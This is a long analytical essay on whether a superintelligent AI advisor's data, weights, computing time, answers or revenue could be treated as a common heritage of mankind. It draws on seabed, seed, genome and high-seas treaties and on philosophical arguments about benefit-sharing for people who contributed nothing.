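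Part of the case for acting before mining starts is that if no government knows which countries will profit, each has some reason to prefer a fair division, in case it turns out to be one of the losers. There are also no mining companies yet with profits to defend. Once mining starts, the winners know who they are and can calculate what sharing would cost them.

Governments in 1979 could already guess who would mine the Moon first and who would be asked to share, because only the United States and the Soviet Union had brought back material from it. Acting early also meant that no government urgently needed an agreement. The L5 Society's members cared a great deal about lunar ore, while hardly anyone in a poor country had reason to campaign for a share of it.

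States have made other early agreements that lasted. They concluded the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, two years before anyone walked on the Moon, and agreed in 1991 to ban mining in Antarctica, where nobody had mined. Both agreements mainly require states to refrain from certain activities, and neither requires a successful country to hand over part of its earnings, a requirement that is much harder to accept.

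Defenders of early rules can reply that the Moon Agreement never tested their idea, because its drafters postponed the hardest part, dividing the benefits, until mining was about to become feasible, when the likely miners would have most to lose by agreeing. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, but the seabed negotiators did write detailed payment rules before anyone could mine, and industrial states had them removed in 1994.

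The seabed rules still left non-contributors with more than the Moon Agreement did, because most industrial states had other reasons to join the Convention and accepted a duty to share as part of it. An early promise to share future gains therefore seems more likely to last if the states expected to pay also get something they want right away.

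## Can something people have made be common heritage?

Manganese nodules on the ocean floor and ice on the Moon formed naturally, but a superintelligent advisor would exist only because somebody had paid to build it, and the builder would normally own it.

The difference between found and made things matters for incentives as well as for law. Seabed nodules will still be there if states declare them common heritage and miners stay away. A superintelligent advisor has to be built, and if states announce that they will treat any such advisor as common property, investors may decide not to pay for one, leaving nothing to share.

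States have sometimes treated things that people made as a shared heritage. Under the World Heritage Convention of 1972, they recognise certain monuments, including the pyramids at Giza, as a heritage that the whole international community has a duty to help protect. But the treaty does not override national sovereignty or property rights, so Egypt keeps the pyramids and the ticket revenue. Seeds, genes and genetic data resemble the advisor more closely, because industry can make money from them and other countries have asked for a share.

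### Seeds

In November 1983, the governing conference of FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, adopted a voluntary undertaking on seeds and other material for growing plants. Article 1 called plant genetic resources "a heritage of mankind" that should be available without restriction. The undertaking covered wild plants and landraces, the traditional varieties that farmers have selected over many generations. It also covered newly developed varieties and the lines that breeders were still working on, so governments applied the heritage principle to things that companies had recently spent money to make.

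The undertaking offered non-contributors access but no royalties. Under Article 5, governments and institutions would supply samples for research and breeding, whether free of charge, in exchange for other samples, or on agreed terms.

This was a problem for countries with seed industries, many of which gave breeders exclusive rights over new varieties. The dispute had begun before the conference adopted the text, according to *Twenty-second Session of the FAO Conference, Rome, 1983*. Some countries stayed out and others joined with reservations. UPOV, the international union that protects breeders' rights, was asked to help draft an interpretation of the disputed articles.

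The governments retreated in two steps, recorded in the annexes to FAO's *International Undertaking on Plant Genetic Resources*. In 1989 they agreed that breeders' rights were compatible with the undertaking, and that "free access" did not mean free of charge. In return they recognised "farmers' rights", based on generations of farmers' work conserving and improving crops. The international community would hold these rights in trust, and an international fund would implement them. In 1991 the governments made the heritage principle subject to each state's sovereignty over its own plants, and allowed breeders to withhold lines they were still developing.

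The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity made national control over genetic material binding. A government may decide who collects the material in its territory and on what terms. Companies that profit from it should share the benefits with the country that provided it. Developing countries also won a promise of access to technology, but on terms that respect patents. The preamble calls conservation a "common concern of humankind", which gives other countries a reason to help protect a forest but no share of what it produces.

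The order of these steps helps explain why developing countries gave up a principle they defended for the seabed. Most landraces came from their territory, while the largest seed companies were in industrial countries. Once breeders had exclusive rights, a company could take a sample of Ethiopian barley, breed a new variety from it and sell the seed back to Ethiopia. Sovereignty at least let Ethiopia ask for something in return.

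The change also left fewer countries with a claim, because only those that supply a useful plant can now negotiate a payment. The 1992 rules are therefore a poor model for a country that has nothing an AI company needs.

Governments later rebuilt part of the common pool through a 2001 treaty on plant genetic resources, which now has 155 parties and covers 35 groups of food crops and 29 forage species. Anyone who wants seed from the pool signs a standard contract. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–29 November 2025* (2025) describes two ways to pay. A company can pay 0.77 per cent of its sales of a new product that contains material from the pool, if it restricts other breeders' use of that product. Or it can pay 0.5 per cent of its sales of all seed and similar products of the same crop.

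Suppose a company breeds a new wheat from the pool, restricts its use and sells $100 million of its seed. It owes $770,000 under the first option. If the company sells $300 million of wheat seed altogether, it owes $1.5 million under the second option. But a company that chooses the first option and leaves its new wheat open to other breeders owes nothing.

Companies that use the pool have paid little under the treaty. In November 2025, Spain, speaking for the European group, pointed out that only 2 per cent of contributions to the treaty's benefit-sharing fund were mandatory payments by users. The fund approved 28 projects worth $11 million in its latest round, mostly with money from other sources.

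At the same meeting, in Lima, governments failed to agree on reforms after 12 years of talks. Most developing countries, citing national sovereignty, were uneasy about opening the pool to all crops. Many developed countries refused to include genetic sequence data in the contract because it had no agreed definition. This leaves a growing gap, since a breeder who can work from a published sequence may never need to order the seed or sign the contract.

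### The human genome

UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a declaration on the human genome in 1997. At the time, publicly funded laboratories were sequencing human DNA, and companies were applying for patents on genes. The declaration calls the genome the heritage of humanity, but only "in a symbolic sense".

Without that qualification, the genome might have been common heritage in the same sense as the seabed. An international agency might then claim a say over material in every person's cells, and companies might lose their patents on tests and drugs. The declaration instead says that the genome "in its natural state" must not give rise to financial gains, and that the benefits of advances in genetics should be available to all. It created no fund or agency and does not bind states.

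Scientists in poor countries did get access to the genome, but in another way. In 1996, leaders of the public sequencing project met in Bermuda and agreed to release new data, normally within a day. Anyone with an internet connection can still download the human genome for free. The project's funders could insist on releasing the data because they were paying for the work. A government that paid for part of an advisor could similarly demand that the advisor's answers be released, but a government that paid nothing would have to persuade a contributor to demand it.

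### Genes from the high seas

The high-seas biodiversity treaty, in force since 17 January 2026, goes further by covering both genetic material from marine life outside national jurisdiction, such as a heat-resistant bacterium from a deep-sea vent, and the digital sequences that laboratories produce from that material. No state may claim sovereignty over the material. The treaty's general principles include both common heritage and the freedom of marine research, so states that disagreed about which should govern marine genes could all accept the text.

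Non-contributors get both access and a claim to benefits. Parties must ensure that users under their jurisdiction deposit samples and sequences in public collections, generally within three years of starting to use them. Developed countries must also pay a special fund an amount equal to half their dues to the treaty's budget each year, even if their companies have sold nothing. A country with dues of $2 million pays another $1 million.

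The conference of the parties will decide what companies pay to use the material. It could choose a percentage of sales or payments when a product reaches a certain stage of development. If the parties cannot reach consensus, three-quarters of them can set the terms, though a country may delay applying them to itself for up to four years. A single industrial state therefore cannot block a payment formula, whereas it can on the Council of the International Seabed Authority.

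Developing countries had an easier choice here than with seeds. A vent bacterium on the high seas belongs to no country, so they could demand a share without opening their own forests and farms. An advisor in a data centre on American or Chinese soil would be much more like Ethiopian barley, because it would be inside one country's territory, although the country refusing to share it would be rich.

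### The Cali Fund

A genetic sequence records the order of the chemical units in DNA. It is easy to copy, and a laboratory that downloads it may not need the plant or animal it came from. A company may also compare millions of sequences from many countries before it designs one product, so it is hard to say which country deserves payment.

In November 2024, parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed on a way to avoid this problem at a meeting in Cali, Colombia. They invited larger companies in industries that use genetic sequences to contribute 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue to a common fund. The companies do not have to trace any sequence to its source. The fund opened in February 2025, and at least half of its money should support indigenous peoples and local communities.

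A drug company with $10 billion in revenue and $1.5 billion in profit would pay $10 million under the revenue formula or $15 million under the profit formula. It may pay nothing, because the rates are only suggestions. The list of industries includes AI services related to genetic sequences, so the operator of an advisor that designed drugs from sequence databases could already be asked to contribute.

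The Cali Fund shows how a large group might seek payment for material that a company has mixed together so thoroughly that its sources can't be traced. But it gives no one a right to the company's products, and a company that ignores the request breaks no rule.

In these cases, governments were willing to share a raw material, and sometimes to charge for its use, but they rarely treated what people made from it as common property. The UNESCO declaration protects the genome in its natural state, and users of the plant treaty's pool may not claim rights that limit access to seed "in the form received". Seabed miners own the metal once they recover it. The 1983 undertaking did cover finished products, but it gained exceptions for breeders' work within eight years.

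### Proposals to treat AI as common heritage

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Common Heritage of Mankind*, Khong and Mon (2023) applied the principle to the components of AI, which they described as data, the algorithms that learn from data, and the resulting models. Developers would treat basic components as an intellectual commons, free from certain intellectual property rights, so that people everywhere could build new applications. Khong and Mon considered open-access and open-data licences, which let anyone copy and reuse a work, as possible tools.

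This could help a university in Ghana that wants to adapt an existing model to local crops. It would do less for a country that wants to consult the most capable advisor. An open licence depends on the owner's consent, and the owner of a leading model has strong reasons to refuse. Even a law that cancelled every patent and copyright in the model would not force the owner to hand over a secret file. A country that got the file would still need the chips to run it.

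Tzimas, in *Artificial Intelligence as Global Commons and the “International Law Supremacy” Principle* (2018), was concerned with much more advanced systems. He proposed a treaty under which an AI's legal status would change as it became more autonomous. Current AI is property. A future AI with a mind of its own might become a legal person, with rights and duties. The international community would govern an AI between these two stages, along with its creations, as a global commons under the rules of common heritage.

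Tzimas thought that nobody should receive a patent on what an autonomous AI invents, for two reasons. First, a company should not own an invention that the AI's original programming did not cause, because owning it would give the company an unfair advantage over everyone else. Second, the development of such powerful technology should not depend on the pursuit of private profit.

The argument about causation is weak. A company may not foresee an answer, but it still chose the training method, paid for the chips and ran the machine. Plant breeders do not foresee every seedling either, and the law may still give them rights over a new variety. The argument from importance is better because it does not depend on who caused the invention. But electricity and antibiotics were also enormously important, and states did not make them common heritage.

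Abolishing patents could also make knowledge less available. An inventor must publish an invention to obtain a patent, and other people can use it freely once the patent expires. An operator that could not patent its advisor's answers might keep them secret for as long as possible.

Tzimas acknowledged that AI is not a space like the seabed or the Moon, but borrowed the common heritage rules as a framework for public control. He did not design an agency, a payment system or a way to divide computing time. It is also unclear when common ownership would begin, because that depends on a degree of autonomy that nobody yet knows how to define. Common ownership would end when the AI became a legal person, so other countries could lose their claims just as the system became most useful.

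Kop (2020), in *AI & Intellectual Property*, proposed more narrowly that an AI creation or invention should be public property if no human had contributed enough to it. The owner would keep the machine, since the proposal covers only its output. It is hard to decide how much human input is enough. Someone who asks an advisor for "a cure for malaria" has contributed very little, while a team that spends a year refining its questions and testing the replies has contributed a good deal. Every company would have reason to describe its work as the latter.

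Lawyers have applied the principle to other inventions. *Cyberspace as a Common Heritage of Mankind* (Al Asyari, 2023) discusses applying it to the internet, whose servers are also in national territory. None of these proposals has become law, so a country could not rely on them in court. Those about AI also tend to treat it as one thing, although a country might have a reasonable claim to an advisor's answers without having any claim to the machine.

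### Dividing the advisor into parts

A country might claim at least five parts of an advisor. Training data is the text and other material the model learned from. Model weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. Query capacity is the computing power available for answering questions. The last two parts are the advisor's answers and the revenue the operator earns from them. The table compares each part with the five elements of common heritage.

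| Part | No appropriation | Common management | Shared benefits | Peaceful use | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Partly fits. Copying takes nothing from the public, but authors own many of the works | Difficult with millions of authors | Possible through a general levy | Has little bearing on most data | Fits, if archives keep the originals |
| Model weights | Conflicts with the builder's ownership | Possible, if the builder accepts a trustee | Copies are useful only with enough chips | Very hard to enforce after release | Easy to store, but newer models may replace them |
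| Query capacity | Conflicts with ownership of the chips | Fits, because an operator can measure and divide it | Fits, as shares of computing time | An operator can refuse some questions | Does not fit, because nobody can save unused time |
| Answers | Fits, if nobody patents or hides them | Someone must decide which to publish | Fits, unless an answer is valuable only as a secret | Nobody can recall a published answer | Fits, because published knowledge can last |
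| Revenue | Owners can keep the rest, as miners do | Fits, through a fund | Fits well, because money is easy to divide | Applies only to how a fund spends it | Fits, if a fund saves some of it |

Training data looks most like an inheritance, because so many people produced it over a long time. IT for Change's *Governing AI for the Cultural Commons* describes the present system as large-scale extraction of creative and cultural resources into proprietary AI. But training on a Swahili novel does not remove the novel from East Africa. An individual author has little bargaining power, because leaving out one book hardly affects a model. A general levy, with rates like those suggested for the Cali Fund, would suit training data better than a system that tried to trace each answer to its sources.

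Authors could also ask for openness instead of money. "Copyleft" licences let people use free software but require them to offer their own versions on the same terms. DigiconAsia's *Digital ethics researchers propose copyleft licensing for AI models* (2026) reports a plan by Yale researchers to extend this to AI. Developers who trained models on open-source code would have to disclose key parts of their systems, including the model's design and training data. That would help other developers more than it would help a country with no AI industry.

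Model weights are easy to copy, so an operator could in principle send them to every government. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, warned that open weights leave power concentrated if only a few organisations control the computing. Brazil might be able to run the model while Malawi could not. Each extra copy also widens access but makes military use harder to prevent, which brings two elements of common heritage into conflict. Sharing seabed royalties does not create this conflict, because a country can receive the money without receiving a weapon.

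Query capacity is the closest match to seabed nodules. It is rival and, as Garrido-Merchán observed, easy to measure. But people can build more data centres, while they cannot quickly make more nodules. Unused computing time is also lost for good, whereas nodules will still be there in a century if nobody mines them. A seabed scheme can therefore reasonably be slow and cautious, but taking ten years to agree on a scheme for computing time would waste ten years of it.

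The advisor's answers and revenue fit the principle best, though whether an answer is worth sharing depends on the question. Both come after the builder has done its work, much as seabed royalties come after the mining. A claim to share in these benefits therefore needs less new law than a claim to own part of the advisor.

### A drug recipe

Suppose the advisor designs a pill for heart disease and writes out how to make it. Sharing the recipe takes no extra computing time, so the operator's cost is lost sales. If the operator expects to earn $5 billion a year from the pill, including $200 million from poor countries, then giving those countries free licences would cost it at most $200 million a year, as long as the cheap pills were not resold in richer countries.

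This is the best case for non-contributors. Many more people benefit, and the operator still keeps most of its income. It would also be fairly easy to write into a treaty, as a duty to license certain medicines cheaply.

Turning a recipe into a medicine still requires testing the pill on patients, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and manufacturing it. If nobody could own the recipe, as Kop and Tzimas would prefer for some AI inventions, a company might pay for the trials and then have to compete with others selling the same pill. Governments could fund the trials or offer a prize, but they would have to find the money. A country with no drug factories would also need to import the pills, so its claim to the recipe is worth most if a manufacturer elsewhere may use the recipe too.

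### Advice for a negotiation

Some advice has positional value, meaning it is valuable only while others lack it. Suppose two countries are negotiating over a river whose water is worth $1 billion a year. Without the advisor, each would get water worth $500 million. If only one can consult it, that country learns when to bluff and when to wait, and gets $600 million. If both consult it, each gets $500 million again.

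| Who has the advice | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $500 million | $500 million |
| Only A | $600 million | $400 million |
| Both | $500 million | $500 million |

Countries cannot share this benefit the way they can share a drug recipe. Country A gains $100 million only because Country B loses it, and the advice is worth nothing to either once both have it. Humanity as a whole gains nothing, so it makes little sense to call the advice a common heritage.

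Country B still has a serious complaint. Without the heart pill, it is no worse off than before the advisor existed, but without the negotiating advice, it loses $100 million a year. A non-contributor may therefore most need the advisor to defend itself when the benefits are least suitable for sharing.

Publishing the advice would remove A's advantage, but it would also reveal A's negotiating plans, and governments would stop asking such questions. The operator could instead let both countries consult the advisor in private, or refuse to advise either. Both options treat the countries equally, but B would need some way to check that the operator was not secretly helping A. B's claim to such a check concerns how the advisor is governed, so a share of the revenue would not satisfy it.

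Some negotiating advice can help both sides. The advisor might notice that one country needs water in spring and the other in autumn, and suggest a dam schedule that raises the total value to $1.2 billion. Each country could then gain $100 million. An operator that refused every question about negotiations would also block this kind of advice, and it might not know whether an answer would help both countries or only one at the other's expense until the advisor produced it.

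### A calculation that takes a week

Some tasks, such as searching for a wheat variety that resists a new fungus, might occupy the whole machine for a week. Nobody else could ask the advisor anything during that time, and the delay to its other work might matter more than the cost of the electricity.

Equal shares would not work well here. If the 193 members of the United Nations split one machine's time equally, each would get about 45 hours a year. A week-long calculation would take the combined shares of four countries, or eight if the contributors kept half of the machine's time for themselves. Saving up would not help much unless the operator let a country borrow time from others and repay it in later years.

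Dividing the advisor's time by population would suit India but not Fiji. An auction would give the time to whoever could pay most, which is roughly what would happen without common heritage. An international committee could instead choose the most useful questions, much as committees of astronomers divide time on large telescopes. But astronomers mostly agree on what a good observation looks like, while governments would have to compare questions about wheat disease with questions about missile defence or new batteries.

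The result of a calculation may be non-rival even though the calculation itself is rival. If the wheat search succeeds and the operator publishes the answer, farmers in every country can benefit, even though only one country used the advisor that week. A small country might therefore gain more from a say in which questions the advisor works on than from 45 hours of its own with the advisor.

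## Do people who contributed nothing have a moral claim to the advisor's benefits?

An operator could share an advisor's answers or revenue without handing over the advisor itself, but that does not mean it owes them to anyone. With no treaty to rely on, a country like Malawi would have to convince the people who paid for the advisor that keeping all the gains would be morally wrong.

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies, including people who made no direct contribution. Both are philosophers at the AI developer Google DeepMind, but the paper gives their own views, not the company's. They use "advanced" to mean technologies that could change many parts of life and create enormous value. A superintelligent advisor would qualify if it worked as its builders hoped.

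A material benefit is one a person can actually enjoy. A farmer with no electricity would gain nothing from permission to log in, but treatment at a clinic that used the advisor might be enough. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would accept free services, low prices or a share of the money. They treat the claim to benefit as separate from any right to a say in how the technology is run, although they think such a right may well exist too.

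In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps for difficult births and kept the design secret for more than three generations, hiding the instrument under surgical drapes while they used it. Other doctors adopted forceps only after Jan Palfijn, a Flemish surgeon, demonstrated his own version in 1723. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed the modern three-point seat belt, and the company let its rivals use the patent for free. Volvo plainly did more good than the Chamberlens, but it is less obvious that the Chamberlens owed anyone access to their forceps.

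### The tree of knowledge

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer five arguments, which rest on human rights, the duty to do good, the luck of birthplace, injustice in the world economy, and what they call the global tree of knowledge. The last of these is the closest to the common heritage principle, because it treats what humanity has learned as an inheritance. It has three steps:

1. Developers build AI from a common stock of knowledge that many people created and many still maintain.
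2. Anyone who actively profits from a joint undertaking owes a fair return to the others in it.
3. Everyone belongs to this undertaking.

If all three are true, AI developers owe everyone a return.

The stock includes the binary arithmetic and logic that Leibniz and Boole worked out long before anyone could build a computer. It also includes the schools, public laboratories, power grids and mines that developers rely on today. In return for what they take from the stock, scientists usually publish what they find. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that publication is sometimes too dangerous and often not enough, since a scientific paper does little for someone who never went to school. They think developers should also fund the health and education of the people who will keep science going.

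### What developers take from others

Few people deny that AI developers depend on other people's work. In *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, the astronomer Peter Williams (2026) points out that companies train the leading models on roughly the whole internet, and that OpenAI has said it could not do so without copyrighted material. Williams compares this with the enclosure of English common land between about 1600 and 1800, when landowners fenced off fields where villagers had grazed animals and gathered firewood. The comparison is imperfect, as Williams partly accepts, because the villagers lost the use of their fields, whereas a copied website is still there for others to use.

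Williams also cites a study by Kandpal and Raffel, who estimated that training text would be the most expensive part of a model if developers had to pay people to write it. Williams concludes that the text is responsible for most of a model's value, but that does not follow. If a model needs both the text and the chips to be worth anything, we cannot use the cost of replacing the text to divide the value between them.

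A future advisor might also depend less on public text. Companies already spend growing sums on private training data, and an advisor could learn partly from experiments that people ran to test its suggestions. Its builders would still have inherited the mathematics, the programming methods and most of the chip design. So the first step of the argument holds, but it does not establish how large the debt is.

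### Whether profiting creates a debt

The philosopher Robert Nozick denied in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974) that people owe something in return for benefits they never asked for. The Mises Institute's *Nozick on Our Debt to Society* quotes his example. Your neighbours find a public address system and take turns broadcasting music, news and funny stories, one person a day. After 138 days your turn comes. You have enjoyed the broadcasts, but Nozick thought you had no obligation to give up your day. By the same reasoning, mathematicians who publish a theorem cannot later demand payment from everyone who uses it.

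Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the neighbour only overhears the broadcasts, while an AI company seeks out public knowledge, processes it on an industrial scale and sells the result. A closer comparison would be a café owner who records the neighbours' broadcasts and charges customers to listen. The café owner much more plausibly owes the neighbours something.

If actively using common knowledge created a debt to humanity, almost everyone would owe one. An engineer deliberately uses Newton's laws to design a bridge and charges for her work, yet few people think she owes humanity a payment. The best answer is probably that the debt grows with profit, so the engineer's ordinary taxes cover hers. A company that earned hundreds of billions of dollars from common knowledge might owe more than its taxes, particularly to people in countries where it pays none.

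Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also point out that Nozick was asking whether the neighbours may force you to pay, and a person can have a duty of fairness that nobody may enforce. They reply similarly to the objection that today's developers were born into a scientific tradition and never agreed to its terms. This saves the moral claim but makes it less useful to a non-contributor, because it doesn't justify enforcing the duty, and a treaty with a compulsory levy would enforce it. Few governments could credibly raise Nozick's objection, however, since they all tax people for services those people did not request.

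### Whether developers have already paid

AI companies pay their workers, their suppliers and their taxes. If a miner has sold his ore at the market price and a teacher has been paid her salary, it is fair to ask what a company still owes them.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that these payments are fair, citing rare-earth miners, teachers, and people who keep transport systems running. Williams compares the trillions of dollars in revenue that AI companies hope for with the low billions going back to the people who made the training material, most of which comes from a settlement of about $1.5 billion between Anthropic and book authors.

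Tax has a similar gap, because the country where a company is headquartered may collect most of the company's tax. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) lists workers, data, public research, minerals and energy in many countries as possible sources of AI's value, and warns that treating this value as belonging only to the headquarters country could deepen inequality.

These replies work well for people who did identifiable work for too little money. But the natural remedy for underpaid miners is better pay, and justifying a benefit for everyone on Earth would take much more argument.

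Contributors who have died pose a different problem, because a company cannot pay them. George Boole, for example, died in 1864, and it is not clear that everyone now alive is his heir. The most promising answer is that science has a purpose, which Francis Bacon called "the relief of man's estate". If so, a company that profits from the work of dead scientists can meet its obligation to them by helping the people they hoped to help.

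Developers might also give back what they owe to the stock of knowledge by adding to it. Williams considers this objection and grants that AI has produced a great many new mathematical results, but replies that most scholars do not work for profit, while AI companies are trying to make fortunes. That is beside the point, since a proof is equally useful to other mathematicians whether or not a company made money from it. An operator could fairly say it had given back a good part of what it owed if it published most of its advisor's answers, but not if it kept them secret.

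### Whether everyone contributed

The claim that everyone belongs to the undertaking is the hardest step to defend. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh raise the cases of fishers, farmers, young children and people on remote islands. They answer that nobody can trace each person's contribution to modern knowledge. Because so many people have contributed, they argue, the practical course is to make sure everyone benefits.

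Suppose that 5,000 people on an island speak a language that nobody has written down. They know which local plants treat infections but have never told an outsider. None of their words or knowledge is in any training data.

Some real communities come close to having contributed nothing. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) compares the strength of 7,613 living languages with their presence online. It classes about 2,000 as "invisible giants", languages in vigorous use that hardly appear on the internet. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but little digital content, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and a great deal of content. The paper describes the invisible languages as absent from training data, which is too strong. A language in vigorous use only had to fall below the median for online presence to enter the category, so some of these languages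 must have supplied a little text.

The gap also tends to grow. As *Structural Silence* (2026) explains, developers collect most training text from the web, so models work better in languages with more web pages, and better models attract more users and investment to those languages.

The islanders cannot rely on the difficulty of tracing contributions, because we know that they supplied no data. One could argue that they contributed indirectly, perhaps because their ancestors domesticated a crop that spread abroad or because they sell fish to a town whose port ships copper. But almost everyone has some link like this. If selling a fish counts as contributing to AI, then "contributing" means very little, and so slight a contribution would earn a very small return. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that the argument may not cover everyone unless humanity also owns some of the natural resources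 that go into the technology.

Even among people who did contribute, the argument from contribution favours the wrong ones. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote the philosopher John Broome, who held that fairness requires giving more to people with stronger claims and something to people with weaker ones. Suppose a company paid $10 billion to language communities in proportion to their share of its training text. Speakers of a language that supplied half the text would get $5 billion, and speakers of one that supplied a millionth would get $10,000. English speakers, whom AI already serves best, would receive a large share. Khanna and Li want to redistribute AI's economic value to the communities whose data developers use, which would give the islanders nothing.

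The islanders may still have a serious complaint because the advisor cannot understand them. A sick islander could not describe her symptoms to it, so she would be excluded from a benefit that others enjoy. But that complaint does not depend on what she or her ancestors contributed to science, so it needs a different argument.

### Common ownership of the Earth

One argument for such a claim starts from natural resources. In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), Thomas Paine argued that the uncultivated Earth was the common property of the human race, so a farmer owned the improvements he had made to a field but owed everyone else rent for the ground. Paine wanted to use the rent to pay everyone £15 at the age of 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50, as a right and not as charity.

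Later philosophers extended the idea to the whole world. Hillel Steiner held that each person is entitled to an equal share of the value of the world's natural resources. Mathias Risse defended a weaker version, in which common ownership guarantees everyone the opportunity to meet their basic needs from the Earth's resources, but not an equal share of them.

The islanders have the same claim as anyone in California, because the only requirement is being human. An advisor needs land, water, metals and fuel, and on Steiner's view its builders owe rent for all of these. But the rent might be small. If an advisor earned $100 billion a year and the natural resources it used were worth $1 billion before anyone worked on them, each of the world's 8 billion people would receive about 12 cents. The other $99 billion would come from labour, machines and ideas, which Paine thought people could own.

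Many poor countries would also dislike the principle. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has much of the world's cobalt, and under Steiner's rule it would owe everyone else a share of the cobalt's value. Developing countries insisted on national sovereignty over their plants for much the same reason.

### The universal destination of goods

In a related principle, the "universal destination of goods", the Catholic Church teaches that God gave the Earth to the whole human family, so everyone has a right to use what it provides. People may own property, but that right is subordinate to everyone's right of use. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026) extended the principle to patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data. He wrote that if a few people control these things and do not share them adequately, they create a new imbalance that contradicts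 the principle.

Extending a common claim from soil to algorithms requires a further argument, because people wrote the algorithms. Leo XIV supplies one by describing property as a way of protecting and managing goods so that they serve the common good. On this view, an owner is something like a steward, whether he found the thing or made it. A person without religious faith could accept this view but would need a non-religious reason for it.

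In *Pope Leo*, Nathan Gardels took the encyclical to support "universal basic capital", which would give everyone a stake in productive wealth in advance. That reading is generous, because in the passages Gardels quotes, the Pope asks for growth that includes the poor from the outset but does not mention giving them shares in companies.

Leo XIV goes further on control than Gabriel and Kasirzadeh. He wants independent checks on digital companies, transparency about algorithms, fair access to data, and ways for people to challenge decisions. He also wants local communities, schools and religious institutions to have a say in choices about data and algorithms. He does not propose a vote for each country or specify the size of anyone's share.

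### Risk without consent

A person who contributed nothing to the advisor might still be in danger from it. Bostrom and colleagues imagined a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If superintelligent AI caused a catastrophe, she could die along with the people who built it. Bostrom and colleagues concluded that fairness entitles her to some of the benefits if things go well.

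They generalised this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for risks that others impose on them, above all when nobody could pay after the event. Unlike a neighbour whose crop a factory has ruined, people who die cannot be compensated afterwards.

This argument should trouble libertarians more than the others do, because Nozick accepted something similar. In a discussion of pollution in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, he wrote that if an activity continues because its benefits outweigh its harms, those who benefit should compensate those who are harmed. Ideally, for example, airline passengers would compensate people who live with airport noise. He worried about polluters who do a little harm to many people, such as 20 cents' worth to every American, because no victim would find it worth suing. He suggested letting lawyers sue on behalf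 of the public and distribute the money.

We can put rough numbers on the girl's claim. Suppose the advisor creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone, perhaps by helping someone design a weapon. If we value a life at $1 million, the builders owe each person $10, or $80 billion for 8 billion people. If the chance is 1 in a million, they owe $8 billion. Nobody knows the true probability, and the amount owed is proportional to it.

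The value the formula assigns to a life matters just as much. Economists usually estimate it from what people will pay to reduce small risks, and poor people can pay less. Using those estimates would give the girl in Azerbaijan less than a child in Boston for the same risk, which is unlikely to be what Bostrom and colleagues intended.

They also cautioned that innovators may give up useful experiments if they must pay for the risks they create but get no credit for the wider good they do. An advisor whose medicines reduced the girl's chance of dying by 1 in 1,000 would have compensated her many times over for a risk of 1 in 100,000, but only if the medicines reached her village.

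Payment also does not satisfy someone who would rather not take the risk at all. Nozick thought that people could forbid some dangerous activities, and that they owed compensation only to those whom the ban put at a special disadvantage. They would have to compensate an epileptic whom they stopped from driving, since nearly everyone drives, but not a manufacturer who was forbidden to use an unusually dangerous process and could earn a living in other ways. Building a superintelligent advisor looks more like the dangerous process. On this reasoning, the girl's village has some claim to a say in whether the builders go ahead, and to payment if they do.

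### The right to science

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". According to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, Latin American delegates championed the clause because they saw access to science as necessary for economic development. René Cassin, a French jurist who helped to draft the Declaration, regarded science as part of the common heritage of mankind, 19 years before Pardo applied that phrase to the seabed.

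The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty, includes a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. Unlike the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it binds its parties, but the United States has not ratified it. Article 27 of the Declaration also protects the "moral and material interests" of authors, so the advisor's builder could cite it too.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on the narrower idea that human rights protect what people need for a minimally decent life. A claim to technology is strongest when nothing else will meet the need. If the advisor designed the only drug that worked against a new strain of tuberculosis, patients in Malawi would have a claim to the drug that outweighed the operator's wish to control it. They would have no such claim to the advisor's help with designing a sports car.

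A claim based on need is urgent but limited. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call it "capped" because it ends once people's basic needs are met. But the cap can rise as technology improves. Nobody in 1800 could demand a measles vaccine, because none existed. If the advisor made good diagnosis cheap, a decent minimum might come to include it.

People also disagree about who has to pay. Many philosophers hold that a patient's own government has the first duty to help. If it cannot or will not, the duty passes to others who can, such as rich states or the company with the drug. The company may reasonably complain that it is paying for other people's failures, but the patient needs the drug no matter who failed.

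### The luck of birthplace

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before age five as one born in a high-income country, and nobody chooses where they are born. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, and that luckier people should help correct this. Access to major technologies has done a lot to make some countries rich, so sharing the advisor's benefits would be one way to reduce the unfairness.

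This claim extends beyond basic needs, because one person's prospects can be unfairly worse than another's even when both have enough to eat. It does not depend on contribution, so it includes the islanders. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe the argument as applying to everyone, but, like the seabed formulas, it supports a much larger benefit for a child in Niger than for one in Switzerland.

Critics can accept that the inequality is unfair and still deny that an AI company must do anything about it, since the company did not decide where anyone was born. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply partly that the world economy is unjust, with trade rules that often protect industries in rich countries at the expense of poor ones. AI companies buy minerals and sell services under those rules, so they are not mere bystanders. This reply helps, but it bases the argument on wrongdoing rather than luck.

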